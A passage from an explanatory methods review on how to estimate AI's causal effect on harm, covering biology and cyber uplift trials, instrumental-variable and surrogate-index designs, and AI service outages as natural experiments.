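AI companies report other trials in system cards, the documents they publish about a model's abilities and risks. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) describes one by Anthropic in which groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The controls had basic internet resources, and the others also had Claude with its safeguards removed. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) gives the uplift as 2.53-fold for Claude Opus 4 and 1.70-fold for Claude Sonnet 4. The Future of Life Institute,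 which rates AI companies on safety, listed no such trial for six other developers.

Some newer trials compare AI models with each other. *RSP Evaluations*, an outside summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes a trial in which participants wrote virology protocols. No participant produced a complete protocol, but those using Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for those using the older Opus 4.6.

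The American company Reflection AI ran a similar study before releasing Beam, its first open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how 20 people without science degrees had five hours to write a laboratory plan for recreating the 1918 influenza virus. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3, a rival open-weight model. An expert graded the written plans. The mean score was 0.4 with Beam and 6.6 with Kimi K3, but 17 of the 20 participants scored zero, and one Kimi K3 user's score of 56 made up about 85% of that group's total.

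Reflection AI concludes that neither model gives novices material help. The many zeros make a large average benefit unlikely on this task, but the trial had no group without AI, so it can't show how much either model helps beyond internet access. It also lacks a usable first stage, because assignment determined which AI people used but had no effect on whether they used AI. It could be a treatment sample only for a different question, such as how using Beam instead of Kimi K3 affects harm.

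| Study | Assignment | AI use | Task performance | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues, 153 people | yes | chat logs, exit survey | core tasks completed by 5.2% with AI, 6.6% without | no |
| RAND, 157 people | yes | refusals reported | easiest attack: +18 points for novices, +5 for technical participants | no |
| Zhang and colleagues, 57 people | yes | platform logs | 4.16 times as accurate with AI | no |
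| Los Alamos pilot, 10 people | yes | direct observation | finished within two attempts: 4 of 5 with AI, 3 of 5 without | no |
| Reflection AI, 20 people | yes | AI in both groups | mean plan score 0.4 with Beam, 6.6 with Kimi K3 | no |

### Controls who use AI anyway

When controls secretly use AI, a trial understates AI's effect. Suppose AI use raises success by 10 percentage points, and everyone in the AI group uses it, but so do 20% of controls. The two groups then differ by only 8 points. Dividing by the true first stage, which is the 0.8 difference in AI use between the groups, recovers the 10 points. But if only 5% of controls admit to using AI, the analyst divides by 0.95 and gets about 8.4.

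In a two-sample analysis, a first stage that is too large would likewise make AI use look less harmful than it is.

One expert interviewed by Paskov and colleagues expects cheating to be a bigger problem in uplift studies than in drug trials, where controls usually have no way to get the drug. Controls can easily open a chatbot in their browser, and search engines now put AI answers above their results. Hong and colleagues blocked AI tools on the study's laptops and network. Zhang and colleagues instead told controls to use a search tab that leaves out AI answers. Their platform logged every request to the models it hosted, but they acknowledge it could not detect AI use elsewhere.

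Pay also affects the temptation to cheat. Zhang and colleagues note that most people doing the written tasks were hourly staff with no reward for good answers, so they had little reason to break the rules. But a person planning a real fraud has a strong incentive to succeed. Paskov and colleagues point out that rewarding success makes a trial more realistic but also gives the control group more reason to cheat.

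Their interviewees suggest letting participants admit after the trial, without penalty, that they broke the rules, and removing those who did. The admissions are useful for an instrumental variable analysis, but removing participants is a mistake. Controls who seek out AI are unlikely to resemble those who don't, so dropping them makes the groups less comparable. The analyst should keep them in the control group and count them as AI users. Hong and colleagues kept the four in their study in the main analysis, and found that excluding them changed none of the conclusions.

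Dropout raises a similar problem. In the laboratory trial, 25 of the 153 participants (13 in the AI group and 12 in the control group) left early or attended fewer than 35 sessions. Among the remaining 128, AI's apparent benefit for growing cells was larger and became statistically significant, with success rates of 79.7% in the AI group and 62.5% in the control group. It is reassuring that the groups had similar numbers of dropouts, but different kinds of people may have left each one. For example, AI might keep some discouraged novices going while frustrating others. The analysis of all 153 participants avoids this problem because it compares the groups as the lottery formed them.

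A trial that strictly blocks access to AI has a clean first stage, but that first stage may be unlike any outside the trial, where a fraudster who lacks access to one chatbot can open another.

### Models that change during the trial

What counts as "AI use" can also change during a trial. In the laboratory trial, ChatGPT-5 became available to the AI group on day 28 of 39, and Claude Opus 4.1 on day 35. Zhang and colleagues added Claude Opus 4 halfway through data collection, although only 11% of participants used it and the researchers found no significant effect on the results.

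A cybersecurity researcher told Paskov and colleagues that a model had started refusing more requests after an update, and that the team could no longer get the earlier version. If an update reaches everyone in the AI group at once, the comparison with controls can remain fair, but it measures the effect of a changing product. If participants have different versions at the same time, assignment to the AI group doesn't mean the same thing for all of them. Fixed, clearly labeled versions would prevent both problems, but the companies would have to agree to provide them.

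Results also go out of date after a trial ends. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), by researchers from RAND and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, re-examines the chats and notebooks from the laboratory trial. It concentrates on the step where participants had to choose DNA fragments to join. The original analysis counted 56 of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials as having asked for the right ones. However, many had ordered several fragments, and the notebooks showed that 27 of the 60 used a wrong combination in their last attempt. Another four used the wrong method.

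That left 29 people who could have succeeded at the bench, and 12 of them did. Bad advice from the AI explained some of the failures, nearly all of which had appeared in the original count to result from poor bench technique. Models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes, so repeating the experiment now might show more uplift.

RAND's cyber trial went out of date even faster. RAND published it on 28 May 2026. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, published four weeks later, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) compared AI agents with the human participants and concluded that AI available in April 2026 had put offensive cyber abilities within much wider reach than the models of 2025 had. An analyst who combined the trial with crime records from late 2026 would be pairing results for one generation of AI with harm done by a later one.

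A control group without any AI also represents fewer and fewer people as AI becomes part of ordinary search engines and office software. Giving the control group last year's model makes the trial more realistic, but if every new model is compared only with the one before, small differences can add up to a large change that no single trial measures. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees calls this a "boiling frog" problem. The trials by Anthropic and Reflection AI that compare one model with another could have this problem.

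Readers often can't tell how much any of this matters, because companies leave out details such as how long participants had to work. Paskov and colleagues attribute some of these omissions to security and commercial secrecy. They cite STREAM, a 2025 standard meant to make the evaluations in AI companies' model reports more transparent.

### Are large trials worth running?

The Los Alamos researchers argue that uplift studies should not be built around hypothesis tests, because people differ too much in aptitude, temperament and motivation, and the outcomes are too hard to measure. They would prefer a detailed record of what happens at each stage, including the kinds of mistakes people make and how they respond to them. When they tried an earlier version of ChatGPT that could see and talk, it kept telling volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had no such button. A pass rate would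 not have shown this error, which suggests a possible safeguard of having AI refuse to give instructions for operating laboratory equipment.

They still see value in a large AI group. Their rule of thumb is that its size should be about the inverse of the chance that an attacker gives up after a failure. If that chance is 1%, the group would need at least 100 people.

A researcher on the laboratory trial argues for large randomised trials in a post for METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Experts and superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting competitions, had predicted success rates of 27% with AI and 12% without. Participants in both groups did far worse, and several people lowered their estimates of the risk as a result. A descriptive study could also have shown how rarely novices succeed, but it would have been a poor test of whether AI made a difference.

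The trial cost $1.9 million, which the author compares with $2.9 million for a leading set of biology test questions. Staffing was a harder constraint than money, because the trial took four people more than a year. Four new leading models came out while it was running. The author accepts that trials can't keep up with new releases and proposes running large trials about twice a year to check whether the quick tests done for each model can be trusted.

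Active Site, which ran the trial, says in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that the main result gives "some confidence there was not a large effect". That seems fair for a very large effect but less convincing for a doubling, which the trial would probably have missed.

The forum post *LLMs didn’t help novices build viruses* argues that novices are the wrong people to study because AI will make experts dangerous first. A *Review of the CB risk determination* that Anthropic made for a later model warns that slow, expert-graded evaluations may be out of date by the time they finish. It calls for new automated tests, but these can't show how people behave when they have access to AI.

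Even an inconclusive trial can be useful for a two-sample analysis. So few people finished the laboratory workflow that the ratio of the two success rates could plausibly lie anywhere from 0.24 to 2.62. The first stage is much easier to estimate because everyone in a trial either uses AI or doesn't. With 76 controls, about 5% of whom used AI, the standard error on that percentage is under 3 points. The bigger danger is that some controls used AI without reporting it. The detailed observation that the Los Alamos researchers recommend would help with this. They are also interested in what people do with the AI, and that information would help an analyst decide what counts as use.

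### No record of harm

The trials measured cell cultures, practice intrusions, test answers and written plans. These are possible steps towards harm, and a task score could at most be a surrogate for harm. The participants were volunteers or paid recruits, whose choices may differ from those of people who want to hurt someone.

Following participants after a trial would not fill the gap. At the invented example's rate of about 4 harms per 1,000 people, a group of 153 would commit fewer than one on average, whatever AI they had.

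Some researchers have instead asked forecasters how laboratory uplift relates to the risk of harm. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, respondents judged that a human-caused disease outbreak would be about twice as likely if a future repeat of the laboratory trial found a fivefold uplift. This forecast is a useful summary of informed opinion, but it isn't estimated from recorded harm.

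None of the trials described here reports a two-sample instrumental variable estimate of AI's effect on harm. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* lists t-tests, exact tests and Bayesian models among the methods used in earlier trials on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. These methods all compare results within a single trial. The Alibaba experiment comes closest to a two-sample estimate, but it had a single set of records and did not measure harm.

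Adding police data to one of these trials would not produce such an estimate, because the researchers assigned access to AI themselves, to a few dozen or a few hundred people, and no police force or bank records who was in which group. A usable outcome sample would need to include some other difference in access to AI that affected far more people and is also recorded in a treatment sample.

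## When assignment and harm were never recorded together

Most ways of splitting assignment, AI use and harm between two files make it impossible to estimate AI's effect on harm, however many people the files contain.

### Three ways to split the variables

| Pattern | One file records | The other file records |
|---|---|---|
| Shared assignment | assignment and AI use | assignment and harm |
| Nothing shared | assignment | AI use and harm |
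| Shared use | assignment and AI use | AI use and harm |

Shared assignment is the standard two-sample design defined in *Data Integration in Causal Inference* (2021), a review of methods for combining datasets. It is the only pattern with a file that records both assignment and harm, which is needed to estimate the reduced form.

Informal descriptions of the method sometimes give the nothing-shared pattern instead, with one file on who had access to AI and another on who used it and what harm they did. The access file yields only one useful number, the share of people assigned, and gives neither the first stage nor the reduced form. The pattern sounds reasonable because the file on use and harm looks like a complete study that lacks only an instrument. If the analyst can match names in the access file to the other file, they can build one complete dataset and don't need a two-sample method.

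A more serious proposal is to combine two datasets that both record AI use. An uplift trial could supply assignment and AI use, and a large anonymous survey could ask people whether they use AI and whether they have committed fraud. The trial would provide the first stage, but the reduced form would still be missing because neither dataset records both assignment and fraud.

### Two worlds with identical files

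An invented example shows that recording AI use in both samples isn't enough. Half of the population is assigned, and the rates of AI use are still 60% among assigned people and 10% among unassigned people. AI users now cause harm at a rate of 8 per 1,000, and non-users at a rate of 4 per 1,000.

In world A, AI use causes the whole gap. Everyone would cause harm at a rate of 4 per 1,000 without AI and 8 with it.

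In world B, AI use has no effect on anyone. Always-takers cause harm at 13 per 1,000, compliers at 6 and never-takers at 2.75, whether or not they use AI. The users are the always-takers (10% of the population) and the assigned half of the compliers (25%), and their average rate is (0.10 × 13 + 0.25 × 6) ÷ 0.35 = 8 per 1,000. The non-users are the other half of the compliers (25%) and the never-takers (40%), and their average rate is (0.25 × 6 + 0.40 × 2.75) ÷ 0.65 = 4 per 1,000.

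| Invented quantity | World A | World B | In the files? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI use among assigned people | 60% | 60% | yes |
| AI use among unassigned people | 10% | 10% | yes |
| Harm per 1,000 users | 8 | 8 | yes |
| Harm per 1,000 non-users | 4 | 4 | yes |
| Harm per 1,000 assigned people | 6.4 | 5.4 | no |
| Harm per 1,000 unassigned people | 4.4 | 5.4 | no |
| Complier effect per 1,000 | 4 | 0 | no |

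Any estimator is calculated from the files alone. Since the files are identical in both worlds, it gives the same answer in both and is wrong in at least one. With larger samples, we would only estimate the same four numbers more precisely. The argument also applies to the nothing-shared pattern, which contains even less information.

The instrument is valid in both worlds, because assignment is random, changes AI use, affects harm only through AI use and produces no defiers. If the survey also recorded whether each person had been assigned, the analyst would find a reduced form of 2 per 1,000 in world A and zero in world B. Dividing by the first stage of 0.5 would give the correct complier effect in each.

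Complier effects more extreme than those in Worlds A and B are also possible. If always-takers caused no harm, compliers would have to cause 11.2 harms per 1,000 with AI to bring the average for users up to 8. If never-takers caused none, compliers would have to cause 10.4 per 1,000 without AI. The same files are therefore compatible with any complier effect from −10.4 to 11.2 per 1,000, even when all the instrumental variable assumptions hold.

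### Designs that look similar but need more

*Identification and multiply robust estimation of causal effects via instrumental variables* (2024) uses a main file with only the treatment and the outcome, and a second file that records the instrument, the treatment and the outcome together. For AI, the second file would be a complete study like Alibaba's with harm as the outcome, which the analyst could apply to a different population. The method works only if hidden traits don't change the size of the effect among people with the same recorded traits, so it needs detailed records on everyone.

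*Identifying causal effects using instrumental variables from the auxiliary dataset* (Shuai, Luo and colleagues, 2023) addresses the shared-use pattern. If one file held all three variables, an analyst could subtract the treatment level that the instrument predicts from each person's actual level. The remainder reflects hidden causes such as motivation, and including it in the regression can remove their influence. An analyst can't calculate the remainder for people whose assignment is unknown, so Shuai and colleagues use the first file to find the average remainder at each level of treatment, then add that average to the regression in the second file.

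This approach needs a treatment that varies in amount, such as hours of AI use. If people either use AI or don't, the average remainder takes two values, one for users and one for non-users, so the regression can't separate its effect from the effect of AI use. The method also assumes a particular mathematical form for the effects of the treatment and its hidden causes. It needs such assumptions because, as Worlds A and B show, the files alone don't determine the effect.

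Shuai and colleagues tried the method on vitamin D and body mass index. The instrument was a gene variant in a Danish dataset of 2,571 people, and the data on vitamin D and body mass index came from an American dataset of 7,539 people. Their estimate was −0.64, with a 95% interval from −28.6 to 27.3. Ordinary regression gave −0.042, with an interval from −0.048 to −0.035. The method's interval is about 4,000 times as wide, so it is almost no help in judging whether the ordinary estimate is biased.

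Shinoda and Hoshino (2021) show in *Estimation of Local Average Treatment Effect by Data Combination* that the effect can also be estimated when individual assignment was not recorded, if assignment rates differed between two known periods or groups. The period or group then takes the place of assignment.

### The surrogate index

A cancer trial may measure tumour size instead of survival, which would take years to observe. An intermediate outcome that stands in for a later one is called a surrogate. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) combines several surrogates into one prediction of the outcome not measured in the trial.

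Their method is built for the shared-use pattern. Their "treatment" is the variable that the experiment randomises, which here is assignment. AI use can be the surrogate, and harm is the final outcome. Let S be the surrogate, or a list of several, and V the traits that both files record, such as age. The calculation has three steps:

1. In the file that records harm, estimate the average harm for each combination of surrogate and traits. This is the surrogate index, μ(s, v) = E(Y | S = s, V = v).
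2. In the trial, give each participant the value of the index that matches their surrogate and traits.
3. Compare the average index of assigned and unassigned participants.

In a simple randomised trial, the estimate is:

Effect of assignment on harm = E( μ(S, V) | Z = 1 ) − E( μ(S, V) | Z = 0 )

When the index is linear, this means multiplying assignment's effect on each surrogate by that surrogate's coefficient in the regression for harm, then adding the products. The sum estimates the reduced form, not the complier effect.

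One of the three assumptions the method depends on is random assignment, which means that assigned and unassigned participants in the trial were alike before assignment, at least after adjusting for recorded traits.

Surrogacy, which Ross Prentice proposed in 1989, means that once we know a participant's surrogate and traits, their assignment doesn't help us predict their harm. In symbols, Y is independent of Z given S and V. Surrogacy fails if assignment affects harm other than through the surrogate, or if the surrogate and harm share a hidden cause.

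Comparability means that people with the same surrogate value and traits have the same distribution of harm in both files. Athey and colleagues note that researchers had relied on this assumption for years without stating it. The file on harm must also include people with every combination of surrogate value and traits that occurs in the trial, or there would be no data from which to predict harm for some people in the trial.

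Athey and colleagues prove that these assumptions together have no testable implications when one file lacks the outcome and the other lacks the treatment. For example, in both invented worlds the index is 8 per 1,000 for users and 4 for non-users. The average index is therefore 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 4 = 6.4 for assigned people and 0.1 × 8 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.4 for unassigned people. The estimated effect of assignment is 2 per 1,000, which is correct in world A but wrong in world B, where the true effect is zero.

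Dividing 2 per 1,000 by the first stage of 0.5 gives 4 per 1,000, which is the gap between users and non-users. When AI use is the only surrogate and no traits are recorded, the index multiplies that naive comparison by the first stage. Randomising access to AI does not correct the comparison.

Surrogacy fails in world B because assignment still carries information about people after we know whether they use AI. Anyone who uses AI without being assigned is an always-taker, while assigned users are mostly compliers, who are less harmful than always-takers.

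| Invented harm per 1,000 | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned users | 8 | 7.2 |
| Unassigned users | 8 | 13 |
| Assigned non-users | 4 | 2.75 |
| Unassigned non-users | 4 | 4.6 |

Athey and colleagues derive a formula for the resulting error. For each value of the surrogate, they multiply the gap in harm between assigned and unassigned people by p(1 − p), where p is the share assigned among people with that value, and divide by the same product for the whole trial. They then average over everyone. In world B, the gap is −5.8 per 1,000 for users and −1.8 for non-users, and each group contributes −1 to the average. The total of −2 equals the difference between the true effect and the index estimate. But calculating it requires the table above, which can't be obtained from either file.

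Hidden causes can also break comparability. Suppose only a tenth of the people in the survey had been assigned, instead of half. In world B, always-takers would then make up more of the users, whose average harm would rise to 10.7 per 1,000. Non-users would average 4.5, and the index estimate would rise from 2 to 3.1 even though AI would be no more harmful than before.

### A test on job training

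Athey and colleagues tested the index on a Californian programme from the 1980s that helped welfare recipients find work. In Riverside County, a lottery had given 4,405 people access to the programme and left 1,040 without it. Researchers followed them for nine years and found that the programme raised average quarterly employment by 6.4 percentage points.

The index was then tested as if the nine-year results in Riverside were unknown. It was built from 13,725 people in three other places, without using their assignments. With each person's employment, earnings and welfare receipt over the first six quarters as surrogates, the index gave an estimated effect of 6.1 points. Assuming that the average effect over those six quarters lasted nine years would have given 11.7 points. The number of surrogates mattered a great deal, since an index based on only the first quarter gave 1.1 points.

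Because the full data existed, Athey and colleagues could also check the assumptions. After they controlled for six quarters of surrogates, assignment predicted an extra 0.4 points of employment, which chance could easily explain. The evidence for comparability was weaker, because employment in Riverside was 1.1 points lower than the same surrogates and traits predicted elsewhere, a statistically significant difference.

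The estimate would be of little use without both assumptions. If Athey and colleagues drop surrogacy, the data are consistent with any effect from −18.6 to 12.4 points. If they drop comparability instead, the range is −7.6 to 19.4.

This case is also unusually favourable because the surrogates include early employment, which is part of the nine-year average that the index is meant to predict. AI use is not part of the fraud it would be used to predict.

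### What each method gives up

| | Two-sample instruments | Surrogate index |
|---|---|---|
| Both files must record | assignment | the surrogate |
| Estimates the effect of | AI use, among compliers | assignment, on average |
| Assignment may affect harm by a route around the middle variable | no | no |
| Assignment and harm may share hidden causes | no | no |
| AI use and harm may share hidden causes | yes | no |

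Instrumental variables and the surrogate index both require that assignment affect harm only through a middle variable, which is AI use in the first method and the surrogate in the second. The fraud briefing in the earlier example would therefore violate surrogacy as well as the exclusion restriction.

An instrument is useful here because it allows for hidden causes of both AI use and harm. For example, people who intend harm may be keener to use AI. The surrogate index lets the analyst work without a file that records both assignment and harm, but it requires that no hidden cause of both the middle variable and harm remains after adjusting for recorded traits. If that were true of AI use, the analyst could compare users with non-users directly and wouldn't need an instrument, as Athey and colleagues point out.

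Their own comparison lists instrumental variables as needing all three variables together. That describes the ordinary version of the method, not the two-sample one.

Even partial information on assignment helps a lot. *Semiparametric Estimation of Long-Term Treatment Effects* (Chen and Ritzwoller, 2023) compares the surrogate index with a related method for cases where the file on long-term outcomes also records the treatment. That method still assumes that hidden causes affect the long-term outcome only through the short-term outcomes, but it doesn't require every effect of the treatment to pass through them. If the survey on AI and fraud also recorded who had been given access, the analyst could therefore allow for some effects of access on fraud that bypass the short-term outcomes.

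For AI and crime, the surrogate index makes the less believable trade, because surveys are unlikely to measure criminal intent well.

### Using proxies for hidden intent

*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (Hung and Chen, 2026) allows the surrogate and the outcome to share hidden causes, such as criminal intent, if the files contain two additional variables that reflect those causes.

One proxy, W, must be in both files. It should be related to intent, but it must be unrelated to assignment, AI use and the other proxy among people with the same intent and recorded traits. A record of fraud from before the AI system existed might qualify, unless the company bans people with such records.

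The other proxy, Q, is needed only in the file on harm. It should also reflect intent, but it must be unrelated to harm among people with the same intent, AI use and traits. A questionnaire about attitudes to fraud might qualify, provided that the answers are unrelated to how much fraud such people commit.

Simply controlling for W is not enough, because an old fraud record is a noisy measure of intent and adjusts for only part of it. Q makes it possible to work out how much the noise matters. Leaving out recorded traits, the analyst looks for a function h of W and the surrogate that satisfies this equation in the file on harm:

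E( Y | Q, S ) = E( h(W, S) | Q, S )

On average, h must predict harm correctly for people with each combination of Q and surrogate. Under the method's assumptions, such an h also predicts harm correctly at each level of intent, even though nobody has measured intent. The analyst then calculates h for everyone in the trial and compares the averages for assigned and unassigned people, as in the ordinary index.

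With suitable proxies, this method could distinguish the two invented worlds. In world B, predicted harm would depend on people's types instead of their AI use. Random assignment gives both groups the same mix of types, so predicted harm would be 5.4 per 1,000 in each and the estimated effect would be zero. In world A, the estimate would still be 2.

The proxies must be informative enough to distinguish every relevant difference in intent. A yes-or-no proxy can't separate three types of people, for example. Harm must also depend on the surrogate, traits and intent in the same way in both files, and W must reflect intent in the same way in both. The method still assumes that no effect of assignment bypasses the surrogate. Hung and Chen explain that such an effect can't be estimated when no file records the treatment and outcome together.

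They tested the method on Job Corps, an American training programme for disadvantaged young people. They randomly split the data from one experiment into two files, which made the files comparable by design, and hid the treatment in one and the final outcome in the other. The surrogates were earnings and employment in the second and third years, and the outcome was weekly earnings in the fourth.

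| Method | Effect on weekly earnings | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Full experiment | 15.30 | 5.49 |
| Standard surrogate index | 7.05 | 3.70 |
| Standard index, with proxies as ordinary controls | 7.30 | 3.69 |
| Proximal surrogate index | 16.43 | 7.92 |

The estimate from the standard index was less than half of the true effect, even though its surrogates were earlier measurements of the outcome. Hung and Chen attribute this to training keeping people out of work for a while. Low early earnings can therefore reflect either investment in future earnings or low ability, and the standard index doesn't distinguish between the two.

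The proximal estimate is much closer to the full experiment's, but its 95% interval runs from about 1 to 32, which also includes the standard index's estimate. The choice of proxies is also questionable. Hung and Chen used a high-school equivalency certificate for W and whether a participant's mother tongue was English for Q. The method assumes that Q has no direct effect on earnings, but speaking English natively could easily have one.

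An equivalent study of AI would need a crime file with measures of both AI use and criminal intent. A researcher who could add these proxies might find it easier to record who had access to AI.

### Task completion as a surrogate for harm

Task completion is another natural candidate for the surrogate, because uplift trials measure it carefully. The index would then need a file that records whether people can complete the same task and whether they later cause harm. None of the trials described earlier comes with such a file. Exam results from a computer security course, linked to later convictions, would be a rough approximation. But Athey and colleagues point out that the surrogate has to measure the same thing in both files, and passing an exam is not the same as completing a practice intrusion.

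Suppose such a file existed for the main invented example, in which assignment raises harm from 4 to 5 per 1,000. Access raises the share of people who can complete a practice fraud from 20% to 30%. Without access, everyone who commits fraud belongs to the 20% who can complete the task, so there are 20 frauds per 1,000 people in that group. Applying the same rate to the 30% gives a prediction of 6 frauds per 1,000 assigned people. The index therefore overestimates the effect of access as 2 per 1,000, twice the true figure.

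The index is too high here because the people who gained the ability cause harm at a rate of only 10 per 1,000. That would happen if most people who intended to commit fraud had already learned how. The index could also be too low. If AI mainly helped people who had long wanted to commit fraud but lacked the skill, they might be more dangerous than those who could already do it. A trial with ordinary volunteers can't show which is the case, because the volunteers have no reason to reveal what they would do with the skill.

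Materials and detection are less of a problem as long as AI doesn't change them. If most people who can grow a virus can't get one, few of them will cause harm, and the index will reflect that. But AI could help people find a supplier. The biology trial described earlier provided the materials, so its results wouldn't show this effect.

Suppose, again in the invented example, that AI also made it easier to avoid getting caught, and that the fraud rate among people who could already commit fraud rose from 20 to 25 per 1,000 as a result. That would add one fraud per 1,000 people overall without changing anyone's task score, so the index would miss it. If AI makes fraud harder to detect, the police records in the harm file will also contain fewer of the frauds that AI made possible.

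Completing a task with AI may also mean something different from completing it without AI. Athey and colleagues give the example of using ad clicks as a surrogate for purchases. Clicks on informative ads may predict purchases well, but a clickbait ad can attract many clicks from people with no interest in the product. They see a similar risk in "teaching to the test," where a programme raises scores without the long-term benefits that scores usually predict. Someone who completes a practice intrusion by copying instructions from an AI may be unable to cope when a real network behaves differently from the practice one, but may cope well if they still have the AI.

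Intermediate outcomes have sometimes improved without a clear benefit later on. At Alibaba, AI helped agents identify customers' problems faster but had no detectable effect on whether customers came back with the same problem. Liu, Levis and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Effect Estimation Under Uncertain Statistical Surrogacy*, give the example of aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug that won accelerated approval because it reduced amyloid plaque in the brain, although two large trials had conflicting results on whether it helped patients.

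Using several surrogates can help, because AI may affect harm in several ways. In *Targeting for long-term outcomes*, Yang, Eckles and colleagues (2020) note that it is hard to find a single variable that plausibly satisfies surrogacy. To help *The Boston Globe* decide which digital subscribers to offer a discount, they predicted long-term revenue from six months of payments and reading habits. The resulting rule performed about as well as one based on actual long-term revenue. An uplift trial could similarly record whether participants finish the task and whether they can find materials, recover from mistakes and avoid detection. But the newspaper's surrogates included early payments, which are part of long-term revenue, and a trial of AI misuse can't ethically let early harm occur in order to measure it.

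The choice of surrogates also affects how to run the trial. Kawato (2026), in *Adaptive experiments with observational data*, simulated an experiment on whether coupons increase customers' long-term spending. Compared with giving everyone an equal chance of a coupon, choosing participants and assigning coupons to measure the surrogate index precisely reduced the variance of the long-term estimate by 13.1%. Doing the same for immediate purchases increased that variance by 9.8%. A trial designed to measure one task score as precisely as possible could therefore be less informative about harm.

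Even if surrogacy and comparability fail, the index still measures the effect of access on predicted harm. This would be a reasonable way to summarise an uplift trial with many tasks, since it gives more weight to tasks that predict harm in the other file. However, the result would not be an estimate of the number of additional crimes.

*Evaluation of Surrogate Endpoints Based on Meta-Analysis with Surrogate Indices* (2025) recommends evaluating a surrogate before it replaces the real outcome, by comparing treatment effects on the two across many trials. Liu and colleagues instead propose checking surrogate-based estimates against one that doesn't assume surrogacy, which requires the trial to record the real outcome for at least some participants. Neither approach is possible for AI and harm until someone has recorded harm and assignment to AI assistance for the same people.

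A dataset that allowed these checks would already let the analyst estimate the reduced form, so no surrogate would be needed to study the AI system it covers. The dataset could still help researchers study later systems. Athey and colleagues suggest building a public library of surrogate indices that have matched long-term results in past experiments. If a set of task scores had correctly predicted the harm from one generation of AI, researchers would have some reason to trust those scores for the next generation before its crime records were available.

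## Which changes in AI access could serve as instruments for harm

A two-sample estimate needs an instrument that exists in both samples and means the same thing in each. Random assignment in an uplift trial doesn't qualify, because it applied only to the trial's participants.

Researchers could ask participants for permission to look them up in criminal records later, but a few hundred people would commit too few crimes to analyse, and those who plan to commit fraud are unlikely to agree. Testing how an unfiltered model affects crime also raises an ethical problem, because researchers would have to give people the model and wait to see whether anyone got hurt. A lottery for free subscriptions to a product already on sale would be easier to defend, but the losers could buy the product themselves.

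Control groups are also getting harder to recruit. METR (2026) reported that more software developers were declining to join its trial because they didn't want to work without AI, which probably made its estimate of AI's benefit too low. A trial that tracked participants through crime records would have to keep its control group from using AI for months or years.

### Reconstructing assignment from date and place

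The draft lottery study worked because military and earnings records both contained dates of birth. The equivalent for AI is a change in access that depended on date and location. Usage logs have a timestamp and usually a country, and so do most records of fraud or intrusion. An analyst who knows when an AI system was available in each country can therefore mark whether it was available for each record in both datasets, even if the crime records don't mention AI.

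If the rates of AI use and fraud in the invented example came from months with and without access instead of from a lottery, the estimate would still be 2 per 1,000. Nobody would have to give the police a list of names.

Fraud and AI use both vary with the season, the weekday and the hour, so the analyst has to adjust for these in both datasets. The dates in the two may also refer to different events, since an AI log records when someone typed a prompt and a police file may record only when the victim complained.

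Location is a bigger problem, because crime records usually give the victim's location and the logs give the user's. Suppose half of the frauds recorded in the invented country are committed from abroad, where access never changed, and half of the frauds its own residents commit are recorded abroad. Recorded fraud then differs by only 0.5 per 1,000 between months with and without access, and the estimate falls from 2 to 1.

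### Outages

Service outages are the most common change in access, and several researchers have used them as natural experiments. *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?* (Cheng, Lin and Zhao, 2025) found that stock trading fell when ChatGPT was down. *Accounting for AI in the stock market* (Lee) found a drop of about 6% on the New York Stock Exchange during eight major outages between February and August 2023. *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding* (He, 2026) compared five-minute intervals and found that trading by private investors fell by 5.6% during outages, with no effect in a placebo test.

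The study closest to a two-sample analysis of harm is about trading bots on Ethereum, a public blockchain. The bots profit from price gaps between exchanges, and some exploit other traders directly. In a "sandwich attack", for example, a bot buys just before a victim's order pushes the price up and sells right after. Wu (2026), in *AIDA*, built a registry of 5,868 outages and other incidents at 30 AI and computing providers, then matched it by date and hour to Ethereum's ledger. The ledger records when people release new trading programs and when those programs trade, but not AI use.

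On the day of an eight-hour disruption at Anthropic or OpenAI, the number of accounts releasing new trading programs fell to 67% of its usual level (95% interval 49% to 92%). Over the next three days it was 82%, 66% and 123%. The same people's total program releases, mostly unrelated to trading, hardly changed, and bots that were already running kept trading as usual. Wu concludes that developers use AI to write the bots, which then run without it. The rebound on the third day after the disruption could be due to developers catching up on delayed work, or to chance.

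This is a reduced form without a first stage. Completing the estimate would require a treatment sample that measures how much AI use falls among such developers during the same outages. Without one, we can't tell whether the one-third drop in releases reflects a small effect on many developers or a large effect on a few. The stock market studies also lack a first stage.

Whether outages are unrelated to the hidden causes of harm depends on why they happen. Among the disruptions in Wu's registry with a stated cause, 27% came from a failure at a cloud provider, 20% from a change the AI company made to its own systems, 19% from too much demand, 15% from software bugs and 14% from network routing. Outages caused by heavy demand are suspect because hours of heavy AI use may also be busy hours for fraud. Cloud failures threaten the exclusion restriction because they can also take down the shops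 and banks where fraud happens, though adjusting for them left Wu's main result unchanged. Software bugs and faulty system changes are the best candidates, but AI companies leave the cause out of 95% of their status reports.

Other events can coincide with outages and distort a comparison, even one that covers many outages. Wu also looked at liquidations, the forced sales that happen when a borrower's collateral loses too much value. Across 156 outages, liquidations occurred at a quarter of their rate on nearby days (95% interval 0.11 to 0.61). The outages may not have caused this drop, because other bots traded normally and, among outages with complete data, part of the shortfall came before the outage. Wu leaves the drop unexplained. Liquidations come in bursts when prices move, so a few unusual days can dominate the comparison. Fraud can also come in bursts, for example after someone leaks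 a database of passwords.

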